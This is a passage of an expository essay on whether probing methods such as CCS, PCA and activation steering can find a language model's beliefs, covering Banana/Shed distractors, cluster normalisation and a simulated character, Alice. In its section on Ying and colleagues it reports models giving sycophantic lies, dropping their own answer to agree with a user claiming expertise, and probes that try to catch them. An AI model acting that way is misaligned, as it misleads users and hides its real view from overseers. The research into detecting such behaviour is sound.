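### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein combine these ideas into four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The better a representation meets each standard, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. Their aim is partly practical, so a state that functioned as a belief inside the model would not count if nobody could measure or interpret it.

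Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Language models perform well at many tasks, and we attribute beliefs to them partly to explain this success. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity. They admitted that this is more appealing in principle, since someone who controlled a model's training text could fill it with falsehoods that the model would be reasonable to believe. They rejected it because nobody knows which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the high-quality text on the internet.

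Coherence here covers more than the CCS loss measures. It applies to logical combinations of sentences and also to pairs such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which describe the same situation although neither contains "not", "and" or "or". If a method gave very different results for the two sentences, we would not know where the model believed the cup was.

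Uniformity requires that one method of reading the representation work on every subject. A direction that stood for truth in geography and for falsehood in arithmetic would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this standard as useful to the interpreter, since a model could track the truth piecemeal, leaving nobody able to read its representation on a new subject. Better tools might make the standard easier to meet. If the truth of compound sentences reliably showed up in later layers than the truth of simple ones, a method that read each kind of sentence at the appropriate layer would still be uniform.

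The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output, as a thinker relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then finds the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes them towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, because it offers at least some protection, the researcher has evidence that the model was relying on that representation as a belief.

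This test is hard to design because a belief's effects depend on what the believer wants. An honest adviser and a swindler both do better with true beliefs, but they say quite different things. Since nobody has a full account of how a language model chooses its words, a researcher often can't predict how a change in its beliefs should affect what it says.

### Testing "Banana"

Suppose a researcher adds the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of her yes-no questions. One candidate feature marks "yes" as the right answer to every question that ends in "Banana" and "no" as the right answer to all the others. It marks one half of every contrast pair true and the other half false, so its CCS loss can be zero. Herrmann and Levinstein don't discuss this feature, but their standards are easy to apply to it.

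Testing for broader coherence is enough to expose it, without any labels. When she adds the meaningless word "Banana" to a question that lacked it, the verdict on whether cats are mammals changes from "no" to "yes", though a change in wording alone shouldn't affect the answer.

Checking the feature's accuracy also exposes it. She chose the questions at random, so the feature should be right about half the time. It tracks a word perfectly but carries no information about mammals. Triangulation leads to the same diagnosis, because she and the model are both responding to a word on the page when the verdict changes.

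The feature does well on uniformity, though, since the rule is the same for animals, sums and oceans. Lewis's generativity principle would not exclude it either, because the rule is about as simple as a rule can be.

Whether the feature passes the test of use depends on the prompt. Ordinarily, altering the feature should not change what the model says about cats. But suppose the prompt begins with ten solved examples in which the right answer is "yes" whenever the question ends in "Banana". A model that picks up patterns from its prompt might then start using the word as a clue, and altering the feature would change its answers even though the feature is still not a belief about cats.

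| Test | "Ends in Banana" | "What most people would say" |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite verdicts within a contrast pair | Passes | Passes |
| Same verdict when the wording changes | Fails | Mostly passes |
| Right about settled questions | Fails | Mostly passes |
| One rule for all subjects | Passes | Passes |
| Altering it changes the model's answers | Usually fails | Could well pass |

The second column shows how much the extra tests add. The third shows that they may add little against the most important rival, the model's estimate of what people would say. A model that predicts human writing would be expected to use this estimate, so the estimate might even do better on the last test than the model's own view.

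### Changing the activations to see what happens

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested directly whether models use the directions that probes find. They studied two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and then used the probes' directions to alter how the models processed statements about what Spanish words mean. Each prompt contained two solved examples and a new statement, and ended where the model had to write "TRUE" or "FALSE".

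The researchers added the probe's direction to the model's activations at the end of each false statement it processed, and subtracted it for true statements. They scaled the direction so that adding it would change the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one.

To measure the effect, let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over the statements. For false statements:

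effect = (D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is normally −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the push raises D for false statements to 0.2, the effect is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. The effect is 0 if the push did nothing, and 1 if it made the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

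Marks and Tegmark compared CCS with two methods that use labels. Logistic regression is the usual way to train a probe on labelled data. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
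| | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

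The directions found by CCS influenced the model about as much as those found by logistic regression, so labels did not by themselves give a direction more influence. The difference of means found directions with more influence than either in seven of the eight comparisons. But all three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used a direction.

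The last two rows should make us cautious. Marks and Tegmark trained these probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, so the resulting directions were by design unrelated to truth. The probes classified true and false statements badly. Yet the difference-of-means direction, one of these, moved the smaller model's answers on false statements by 0.70, more than twice as far as CCS did.

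The choice of test statements may explain this. Among the Spanish statements, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gives to the text, so a push towards "likely" resembles a push towards "true". When "not" is added to the same statements, the correlation is −0.89. Intervening on those would be a better test, because the two pushes should then have opposite effects.

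Any large enough push will disturb a network, so later experiments have added controls to test whether an arbitrary push has the same effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a direction fitted on 200 questions and tested on 617 others. Moving from the strongest push one way to the strongest push the other way had an effect of 9.1 percentage points. The effect was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a perpendicular one, neither statistically significant.

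Other results from 2026 conflict. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), pushing along truth directions switched the labels in almost all cases, except in Alibaba's model Qwen. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found no comparable effect for a direction for correct answers. Pushing either way along it gave much the same result, and the few answers that changed were mostly borderline. The paper's explanation is that a push can make a model refuse to answer, because a refusal is always available, but can't supply a fact the model lacks.

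The effect of a direction can also depend on context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that normally made a model more likely to answer "yes". For questions about chakras, pushing the model's activations along it had opposite effects depending on whether the prompt was empty or contained a full conversation about them. A researcher who had tested the direction only on isolated questions would have predicted the wrong effect within the conversation.

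*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most awkward result for the middle view. Some directions separated true from false across many kinds of statement, while others worked for only one kind. Pushing along the specialised directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction is therefore the best candidate for meeting the standard of uniformity, while the specialised ones are better candidates for meeting the standard of use. If this holds more widely, no single direction may meet all four standards, and researchers would have to decide which standard matters more.

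A model's behaviour may offer another way to test use. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from behaviour alone, partly because we can't pay a model to bet on its opinions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to be more hopeful. It tests whether the beliefs attributed to models predict what they do when they screen patients for kidney disease, play the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecast the results of social science experiments. The attributed beliefs did predict the behaviour of highly capable models, and the probabilities these models stated in words were relatively good measures of those beliefs. This result would not show that stated probabilities are a good measure for a model that had a reason to misreport them.

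### When the interpreter knows less than the model

The main objection to adding correspondence is that the interpreter must know the truth. Where she is wrong, correspondence can lead her to choose a worse feature. If she trusts the reviewers who missed the program's flaw, she will reject a feature that classifies the program as "not secure" and prefer one that reproduces their mistake, a bias that coherence doesn't have.

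Labels can also mislead when the model knows less than the interpreter. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo" in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Anyone with a map can label the sentence false, but a model may never have encountered Bissau in training, in which case it has no belief for the label to match.

Davidson faced a related worry about people. If an interpreter takes a speaker to agree with her, the beliefs she assigns him are true only if her own are, and two people could understand each other on the basis of shared mistakes. Davidson replied by imagining an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world and about what would cause the speaker to accept any sentence. He argued that she would have to use the same method as any other interpreter, so she would find the speaker largely right by her own standards.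 Since everything she believes is true, the speaker really would be largely right.

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that this argument shows only what an omniscient interpreter would find if there were one. Unless she exists, nothing follows about actual speakers. Even if the argument succeeded, it would help little with a language model. A researcher would know that most of the model's beliefs are true, but she would still have to find the feature that encodes them, and she could not consult anyone who knows the answers to the hard questions.

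A more practical reply is that easy cases could help us interpret hard ones. If we trust a foreigner about the rain, we can later learn things from her that we didn't know. Herrmann and Levinstein hope to use settled facts to find a model's representation of belief, then read it on other subjects, even where the model is systematically wrong. This is possible if the representation is uniform, meaning that it works the same way on every subject, because success on geography is then evidence about how to read the model's opinions on economics.

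But settled facts raise the same difficulty as the easy programs. Testing on them can't distinguish truth from "true and easily verifiable online", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein. Settled facts therefore work as an anchor only if the researcher has independent reason to think that the model uses one property throughout.

Ying and colleagues tested how well such an anchor generalizes. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or empirical facts, transferred well to the others. But they did barely better than guessing on sycophantic lies, where the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They scored about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This failure is serious because sycophancy is a clear case of a model's answers differing from its own view.

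A probe trained on every kind of example, including the sycophantic lies, did well. Ying and colleagues identified those lies by first asking the model each question without any information about the user, then looking for cases where it changed its answer. This did not rely on their own knowledge of the facts. So a researcher may be able to get some of the evidence she needs by comparing a model's answers with each other, although this assumes that its first answer was sincere.

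### Can interpretation do without charity?

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that an interpreter can attribute beliefs without assuming that most of them are true. If Davidson were right that interpretation requires this assumption, we could refute scepticism about the external world just by reflecting on interpretation, and the sceptic's worry would never arise. McGinn thinks this consequence is absurd, but Davidson welcomed it, so the argument will persuade only those who already take the sceptic seriously.

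McGinn prefers to attribute perceptual experiences first, and beliefs and meanings afterwards. If we know that a man has the experience of seeing a rabbit, we can make a good guess at what he believes, whether or not a rabbit is there. A researcher has an exact record of a model's prompt, while no interpreter of people has such a record of what they perceive. She could work out what the model ought to conclude from the prompt without knowing whether the prompt is true. It is much less clear what the model ought to conclude from its training data, which contains more text than anyone could read and many contradictions.

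O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, argues against the other half of charity, the assumption that people's beliefs are coherent. He imagines a community whose moral code requires people to believe whatever anyone tells them, and mischievous tourists who tell them falsehoods. The inhabitants have worked out for themselves that the world is round, but they also believe the tourists who say it is flat. They argue fiercely that meat is murder but then eat steak tartare with the tourists, and they say they expect no rain but take their raincoats.

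O'Brien claims that we can understand these people, even though their beliefs are full of contradictions, because we know their moral code and how they came to believe what they do. They never accept a sentence of the form "p and not p". They hold p and not-p as separate beliefs, and act on whichever one is in their minds at the time.

Ludwig's reply to the psychologists who ran the four-card experiment applies here too, since we can spot these contradictions only against a largely reasonable background. The people who hold the contradictory beliefs still put on raincoats to keep dry and give reasons for what they say. But being largely reasonable is a looser requirement than being logically consistent, and O'Brien's example shows that we can still interpret people who hold a great many contradictory pairs of beliefs.

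A language model somewhat resembles these people, since it has learned from millions of writers who disagree, and it may draw on different writers in different contexts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence among the beliefs it measures. It keeps coherence as a standard for comparison and treats departures from it as something to study. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found in 16 models that truth and falsehood were not mirror images, and that a third signal marked statements that were neither true nor false, such as claims about invented towns.

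These findings make the strictness of the CCS loss a practical problem, because the loss penalises both inconsistency and having no opinion. Researchers could instead find a candidate for the model's beliefs by other means and then test it for approximate coherence, which would not lead them to reject opinions that are real but not fully coherent.

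## Is it consistency or prominence that decides what the probe finds?

Many directions may have a low loss, but CCS training ends with only one. Burns and colleagues expected the consistency condition to lead the search to truth. Farquhar and colleagues suspect the search usually ends at the most prominent feature, the one that accounts for most of the variation in the activations.

If consistency decides what the probe finds, CCS should be clearly more accurate than methods without a consistency condition. It should also still find truth when researchers add a prominent feature that has nothing to do with truth.

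### Two methods with no consistency loss

Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means are standard ways of finding structure in unlabelled data. Researchers apply both to the same contrast pairs as CCS, after the same subtraction of means. For each question *i*, they take the difference between the two activations:

dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the top component. The differences average zero, so the top component is the vector *w* of length 1 that maximises

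(w · d₁)² + (w · d₂)² + … + (w · d_N)²

The researcher then answers "yes" whenever w · dᵢ is positive. CCS applies the same rule to its own direction, so the two methods differ only in how they choose *w*.

K-means sorts the differences into two groups. It picks two starting points as centres, assigns each difference to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. One group stands for "yes" and the other for "no". Neither PCA nor k-means can determine which end or group means "yes", so researchers score them as they score CCS, by trying both assignments and using the higher accuracy.

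In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the top principal component (PCA) was right 69.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS. Scott Emmons, whose observation Farquhar and colleagues take up, pointed out that simple alternatives like this reach about 97 to 98 percent of CCS's accuracy, and concluded that the contrast pairs account for most of the performance. But this ratio understates the gap, because any method scored this way gets at least 50 percent. PCA was 2 points more accurate than calibrated zero-shot, which scored 67.2 percent, and CCS was 4 points more accurate.

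Farquhar and colleagues also checked how often CCS and PCA agree. Two methods that make errors independently and are each right 80 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). For every model and dataset they compared, CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict in this way. They take this as evidence that the consistency condition does little, but the evidence is weak, because two methods that both track truth will tend to fail on the same difficult questions. Their accuracy results on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, are stronger evidence. On ordinary prompts, PCA and k-means were at least as accurate as CCS and varied less from run to run.

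PCA does not ignore consistency altogether, however. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show this by expanding the quantity that PCA maximises. If *x* and *y* are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along a direction, then

mean of (x − y)² = mean of x² + mean of y² − 2 × mean of xy

The two squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when *x* and *y* have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. But in PCA, a large spread can make up for a lack of consistency, as these invented scores show.

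| Direction | First pair | Second pair | Mean of (x − y)² | CCS consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 2 | −10 and −2 | 64 | 0.78 |
| B | 3 and −3 | −3 and 3 | 36 | 0 |

PCA would choose direction A, which classifies both halves of the first pair as true and both halves of the second as false, but CCS would reject it. The two methods can therefore give similar results on most datasets simply because most datasets contain no direction like A.

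### Changing the objective

The simpler loss that Fry and colleagues built to imitate CCS lets a researcher adjust the balance between prominence and consistency. Let D be the mean of (x − y)², as above, and let M be the mean of (x + y)², which is zero when the halves of every pair have opposite scores. The loss is

λM − (1 − λ)D

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the spread counts, and the best direction is PCA's top component. At λ = 1 only consistency counts.

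The table shows each method's accuracy in percent, averaged over five datasets, with λ set to the value that gave the best accuracy.

| Model | Random directions | PCA | CCS | Adjustable loss | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 64 | 74 | 69 | 74 | 88 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 63 | 75 | 83 | 82 | 91 |
| DeBERTa | 73 | 86 | 77 | 87 | 91 |
| GPT-Neo | 56 | 57 | 55 | 59 | 76 |
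| Average | 64 | 73 | 71 | 76 | 87 |

PCA did slightly better than CCS on average, but the gap varied widely between models. CCS beat PCA by 8 points on UnifiedQA's decoder and lost to it by 9 on DeBERTa. Adding some consistency to PCA gained about two and a half points, though this may overstate the benefit because Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ.

The directions themselves were mostly different. PCA's directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 to those of CCS, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. So several objectives can lead to different directions with similar accuracy. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs and that the exact loss formula is not essential.

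A more direct test is to remove one term of the CCS loss at a time. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem did this with Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta. They chose five datasets on which CCS works well and trained 30 probes from different starting points for each version of the loss.

| Dataset | Full CCS loss (%) | Confidence term only (%) | Consistency term only (%) |
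|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The confidence term was only meant to prevent the useless solution in which every text gets a probability of 0.5. But it does nearly as well alone as the full loss, while the consistency term alone does about as well as random directions did in Fry and colleagues' tests.

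The confidence term must do more than prevent the useless solution. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent that solution in consistency-only probes by fixing the length of *w* at 1 and removing directions along which the training activations did not vary, but accuracy still stayed between 58 and 77 percent.

Their explanation is that the confidence term pulls the probe towards prominent directions. A confident probe needs scores far from zero. If the length of *w* is fixed, the probe can get such scores only by pointing along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. On the film reviews, the directions found using confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 to the top component, while those found using consistency alone lay almost entirely outside the most prominent directions.

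This also explains why consistency is worth so little alone. Along a direction where the activations hardly vary, every score is close to zero and every probability is close to 0.5. The probabilities of each pair then add up to 1, but only because the probe is measuring almost nothing. Schouten and Bloem argue that researchers should look for directions that are consistent relative to how much they vary. One of their versions minimises a ratio:

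mean of (x + y)² ÷ (mean of x² + mean of y²)

The ratio is 0 if the halves of each pair always have opposite scores, 1 if their scores are unrelated and 2 if they are identical. Little variation along a direction doesn't lower the ratio, because its numerator and denominator shrink together. A computer can find the best direction exactly, without a random starting point. Where CCS was reliable, this direction was almost exactly as accurate.

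### Where consistency makes a difference

Schouten and Bloem also found the best evidence that consistency matters. PCA and CCS did about equally well on the five datasets above when they read the activations at the answer itself, but PCA failed on three of the datasets when it read them at the full stop after the answer.

| Dataset, read at the full stop | PCA (%) | CCS, median (%) | Component that separated true from false |
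|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56 | 92 | Fourth |
| Cities | 51 | 98 | Second |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 93 | Second |

In these cases truth was prominent, but something else was more prominent. Schouten and Bloem think PCA probably chose a direction with high overall variance, like direction A in the invented example. The consistency condition excluded that direction, and CCS found the truth. Prominence alone therefore can't explain how CCS works, even though CCS needs a fairly prominent direction.

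However, a more prominent rival can also be consistent. CCS usually does little better than chance on COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers. Schouten and Bloem looked at the texts that scored highest and lowest on the most consistent direction and found that it tracked how pleasant the chosen event was. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the ending in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2, and the one in which they were gracious scored −2.3. When a man cut in front of the narrator in a queue, confronting him scored 2.3 and smiling at him scored −2.9. The pleasant ending is more plausible in the first case but less plausible in the second, so the direction isn't tracking plausibility. The second most consistent direction was right 70 percent of the time and probably tracked plausibility.

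The method ranks all the directions, so a researcher can see without labels whether one stands out. One direction stood out on Amazon reviews and two on COPA, but none clearly did on other difficult datasets. When no single direction stands out, the researcher learns that other features of the dataset compete with truth, but the ranking doesn't identify which direction represents truth.

### Random probes and interchangeable ones

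Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, asked how accurate a probe has to be before its accuracy is meaningful. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90 percent accurate. On some of the easy datasets, untrained probes with random weights averaged 75 percent accuracy. CCS did better, though in his view not by a huge margin.

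One of the CCS researchers replied that going from 75 to 95 percent accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. He took the success of random directions as further evidence that truth is prominent in these models. That seems right, but if truth is so prominent that an untrained probe can often detect it, CCS's success on these datasets is little evidence that the consistency condition is needed.

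Roger next trained CCS probes over 20 rounds, requiring each new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction reduced it from 92 to 91 percent. Combinations of these directions often worked too, so he estimated that choosing among them would take at least 20 bits, far more than the one to three that Burns usually imagines.

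The CCS researcher objected that 20 directions need not represent 20 different opinions. Suppose every true text has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1, …, −1). Then each number alone separates true from false perfectly, and the directions that correspond to these numbers are all perpendicular but give identical answers to every question. Consistent with this, when Roger removed the direction running from the average false text to the average true one, both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50 percent accuracy. Some readers suspected that this result reflects linear algebra more than anything about language models. The 20 probes' similar accuracies do not show how often the probes disagree, which is what matters for finding a model's beliefs.

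Roger's strongest evidence against the original explanation is that, on questions outside the training set, the trained probes' loss was sometimes higher than that of a probe that gave every text the same probability. The trained probes often classified both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. They still answered correctly because the right answer usually had the higher score.

The CCS researcher replied that he regarded CCS as "an unsupervised clustering method" and cared mainly about whether the clusters were accurate. He added that one could always include the questions of interest in the training data. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a tool, but it gives up some of the original case for trusting CCS on questions nobody can answer. That case relied on the special logical structure of truth.

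### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when another feature is more prominent than truth. They gave the language model Chinchilla a set of IMDb film reviews, each followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". After the label they added a full stop and an irrelevant word, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, so both texts in a contrast pair ended in the same word. They trained 50 probes with each method, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting point of training.

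Without the extra word, every method classified the reviews well. With it, all the unsupervised methods fell to 50 percent accuracy on sentiment. PCA and k-means had sorted the reviews by their final word. CCS's results varied with the random seed, and a substantial number of its probes distinguished Banana from Shed perfectly. A probe trained with labels could still recover the sentiment, so Chinchilla still encoded it. In a plot of the three most prominent components, the reviews also grouped mainly by word and less clearly by sentiment.

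This is puzzling because the final word is the same in both halves of each pair and should cancel when the researcher takes the difference. Laurito and colleagues suggest that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana".

An invented example shows how such a combination remains after the means are subtracted. Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" text scores 8 more than the "negative" text if both end in "Banana", and 2 more if both end in "Shed". Suppose also that the gap is 1 larger for a good review and 1 smaller for a bad one. The average gap is then 5.

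| Review | Final word | Gap between the two texts | After subtracting the overall mean | After subtracting the mean for that word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Banana | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Bad | Banana | 7 | 2 | −1 |
| Good | Shed | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Bad | Shed | 1 | −4 | −1 |

After the usual subtraction, the sign of the gap indicates the final word, not the sentiment. The two texts in each pair can still have opposite scores, so the consistency loss can be zero. The probe combines the label with an arbitrary property, like the probes in Farquhar and colleagues' theorems, but an ordinary training run found this one.

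The effect was weaker in some cases. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, was mostly unaffected by the extra words, although some of its CCS probes still found them. On DBpedia, a dataset of texts to sort by topic, PCA and k-means still found the right answers in Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the answers and sometimes the words. This happened because the right answer lay along the top component and the final word along the second, as the plot for DBpedia shows.

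These exceptions support the prominence explanation, because the methods that look for prominence found truth when it was more prominent than the distraction. In the original T5, truth was present but not prominent on DBpedia, since a labelled probe solved the task while every unsupervised method was close to chance.

Endings more natural than "Banana" can also interfere with CCS. When Roger added short phrases such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate in the last layer of GPT-J, while probes trained on labels were unaffected. CCS was less affected eight layers earlier, and with UnifiedQA it was unaffected at either layer. Canavan and colleagues report a similar weakness in newer methods, most of which found the more prominent feature even when the prompt specified another.

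### The same questions with different instructions

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment with no added distraction. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and wrote the prompt in three ways. In the default prompt, they gave a question and a possible answer and asked whether the answer was true. In the literal prompt, they first told the model to take each question literally, research it carefully, avoid popular myths and decline to comment unless certain. In the professor prompt, they presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

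In Chinchilla, the literal and professor prompts gave higher accuracy than the default, especially for PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on the prompt's wording, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the prompt. Their argument is not conclusive, because asking a model to avoid myths might lead it to work out the answer more carefully. The differences were also less systematic in the two T5 models.

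Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, a model about a tenth of Chinchilla's size. They thought too many TruthfulQA questions were ambiguous, and their results on the dataset varied too much to interpret. They therefore relied on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that also includes many misconceptions.

| Method | Default (%) | Literal (%) | Professor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
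| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Labelled probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The last row suggests that the instructions made the model's existing knowledge more prominent without adding to it, since a labelled probe could read the right answers equally well under all three prompts. With these instructions, PCA came within 2 points of the labelled probe without using any labels.

### Removing the distraction

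If a prominent distraction is the problem, a researcher can try to remove it before training the probe. Laurito and colleagues call their way of doing this cluster normalisation:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. The halves differ in their label and in whether they are true, so both differences should cancel. What remains is whatever the halves share, such as the final word.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group the pairs by these averages. The algorithm needs no labels and decides the number of groups itself.
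3. Subtract the means and rescale the activations as usual, but separately within each group.
4. Train CCS or PCA on the result.

In the last column of the Banana table, the researcher has subtracted 8 from the gaps in the Banana group and 2 from those in the Shed group, which leaves only the sentiment.

They tested this on IMDb reviews with random words at the end. In Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised the average accuracy of CCS on sentiment from 53 to 77 percent, and of PCA from 51 to 81 percent. A probe trained with labels reached 94 percent. They used the clusters only in training and prepared the test reviews in the ordinary way, so the directions found by the improved probes also worked on activations that still contained the distraction. Cluster normalisation usually helped in five other models too.

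The method assumes that averaging a pair removes all information about truth. Laurito and colleagues say this appears to hold in practice but needs more investigation. If every review in the Banana group were good, subtracting the group's mean would also remove the sentiment. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that an imbalance between true and false answers across a whole training set can harm CCS and other contrast-pair methods. Cluster normalisation needs a reasonable balance within every group, which is harder to ensure without labels.

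The method also did not make the probes less sensitive to the prompt. On CommonClaim, it changed each average by at most a point. Laurito and colleagues had expected this, since there was no distracting feature to remove. They say their method does not address how to distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a simulated character as knowing.

### What this does to the comparison with charity

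Cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS by 24 points by changing only the arrangement of the activations. The loss, and therefore the requirement of coherence, stayed the same. None of these researchers discusses the principle of charity, but the result is a difficulty for anyone who sees the CCS loss as a version of it. Davidson's interpreter rejects a reading because it would make the speaker incoherent. In the Banana experiment, both readings were coherent, and CCS favoured the wrong one because that reading matched the larger variation in the activations.

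Suppose the linguist coughs once after some of her sentences and twice after others, and the silent man's muscles react more strongly to the number of coughs than to what she asks. If she takes the strongest reaction as his opinion, she will report that he agrees whenever she coughs twice. No principle of charity supports treating the strongest reaction as an opinion. Lewis's preference for natural properties comes closest, since a prominent feature is in some sense natural for the model. But prominence depends on where the researcher looks. For the comparisons in Llama-2, the direction that separated true from false was the top component at the answer but only the fourth at the full stop, one token later. It would be strange if a speaker's beliefs depended on which of these tokens the researcher examined.

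The method also relies on coherence before the loss is applied. The researcher writes every question with two incompatible answers, so exactly one text in each pair is true. This helps PCA as much as CCS. But it follows from the logic of the researcher's sentences and would hold even if the model had no opinions, so relying on it is not yet charity towards the model. Using the consistency loss does involve an assumption about the model, and at the full stop in Llama-2 that assumption led to a better interpretation than prominence alone, because the more prominent alternative there was inconsistent. But the views of a character in the text would usually be consistent, and a passage that focuses on them could easily make them prominent too.

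## Can a model's own beliefs be told apart from those of a character it simulates?

If a probe finds a character's opinions, they are much harder to tell apart from the model's own beliefs than the word "Banana" would be. To continue a novel or an interview, a language model has to predict what each speaker will say, and it can do this better if it represents what that speaker thinks. A view that the model represents for this purpose is a simulated opinion.

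Suppose a character called Tom believes that the earth is flat, that if the earth is flat then photographs of a round earth are fake, and that those photographs are fake. He also rejects the negation of each claim. A probe for Tom's opinions would have a CCS loss of zero, and it would also satisfy the term for modus ponens that Hänni suggested adding. Any other condition that comes from logic or probability alone can exclude a character only if his opinions are incoherent, because such conditions concern how opinions fit together, regardless of who holds them.

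Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to remove trivial distractions like "Banana" but not simulated opinions. Stricter conditions could even favour the character's opinions over the model's. Sherlock Holmes, for example, reasons more carefully than most people, so a model trained on the stories might represent his opinions as more coherent than its own.

### Alice's opinion of a film

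To test whether unsupervised methods find simulated opinions, Farquhar and colleagues invented a character called Alice. They told Chinchilla that she is an expert at judging the sentiment of film reviews, and that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. They then gave it a review, followed at random by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". Finally, they asked the model for its own opinion and ended the prompt with "I think it is positive" in one half of the contrast pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

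CCS, PCA and k-means all recovered Alice's opinion accurately but failed to recover the sentiment of the review. With "Banana" and "Shed", CCS had found different features from different starting points, but here it found Alice's opinion much more uniformly. A probe trained with labels could still recover the sentiment, so the model's activations did contain it. In a plot of the main components, the reviews grouped first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by their actual sentiment. The methods had the same problem in Chinchilla's other layers.

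One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to distract the probes in Chinchilla and the original T5. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat the opinion, adding sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive". With five mentions, the probes usually detected her opinion, though CCS's results still varied with its starting point.

They also admit that the probes may not have found an opinion at all. A probe that only checked whether the two sentiment words in the prompt were the same would give identical results.

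| Alice's stated opinion | Last word of the text | Would Alice accept the text? | Do the two words match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Yes | Yes |
| Positive | Negative | No | No |
| Negative | Positive | No | No |
| Negative | Negative | Yes | Yes |

This experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the last two columns never differ. A researcher could distinguish between them by rewording Alice's opinion, for example as "Alice loved it".

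### Alice and the companies

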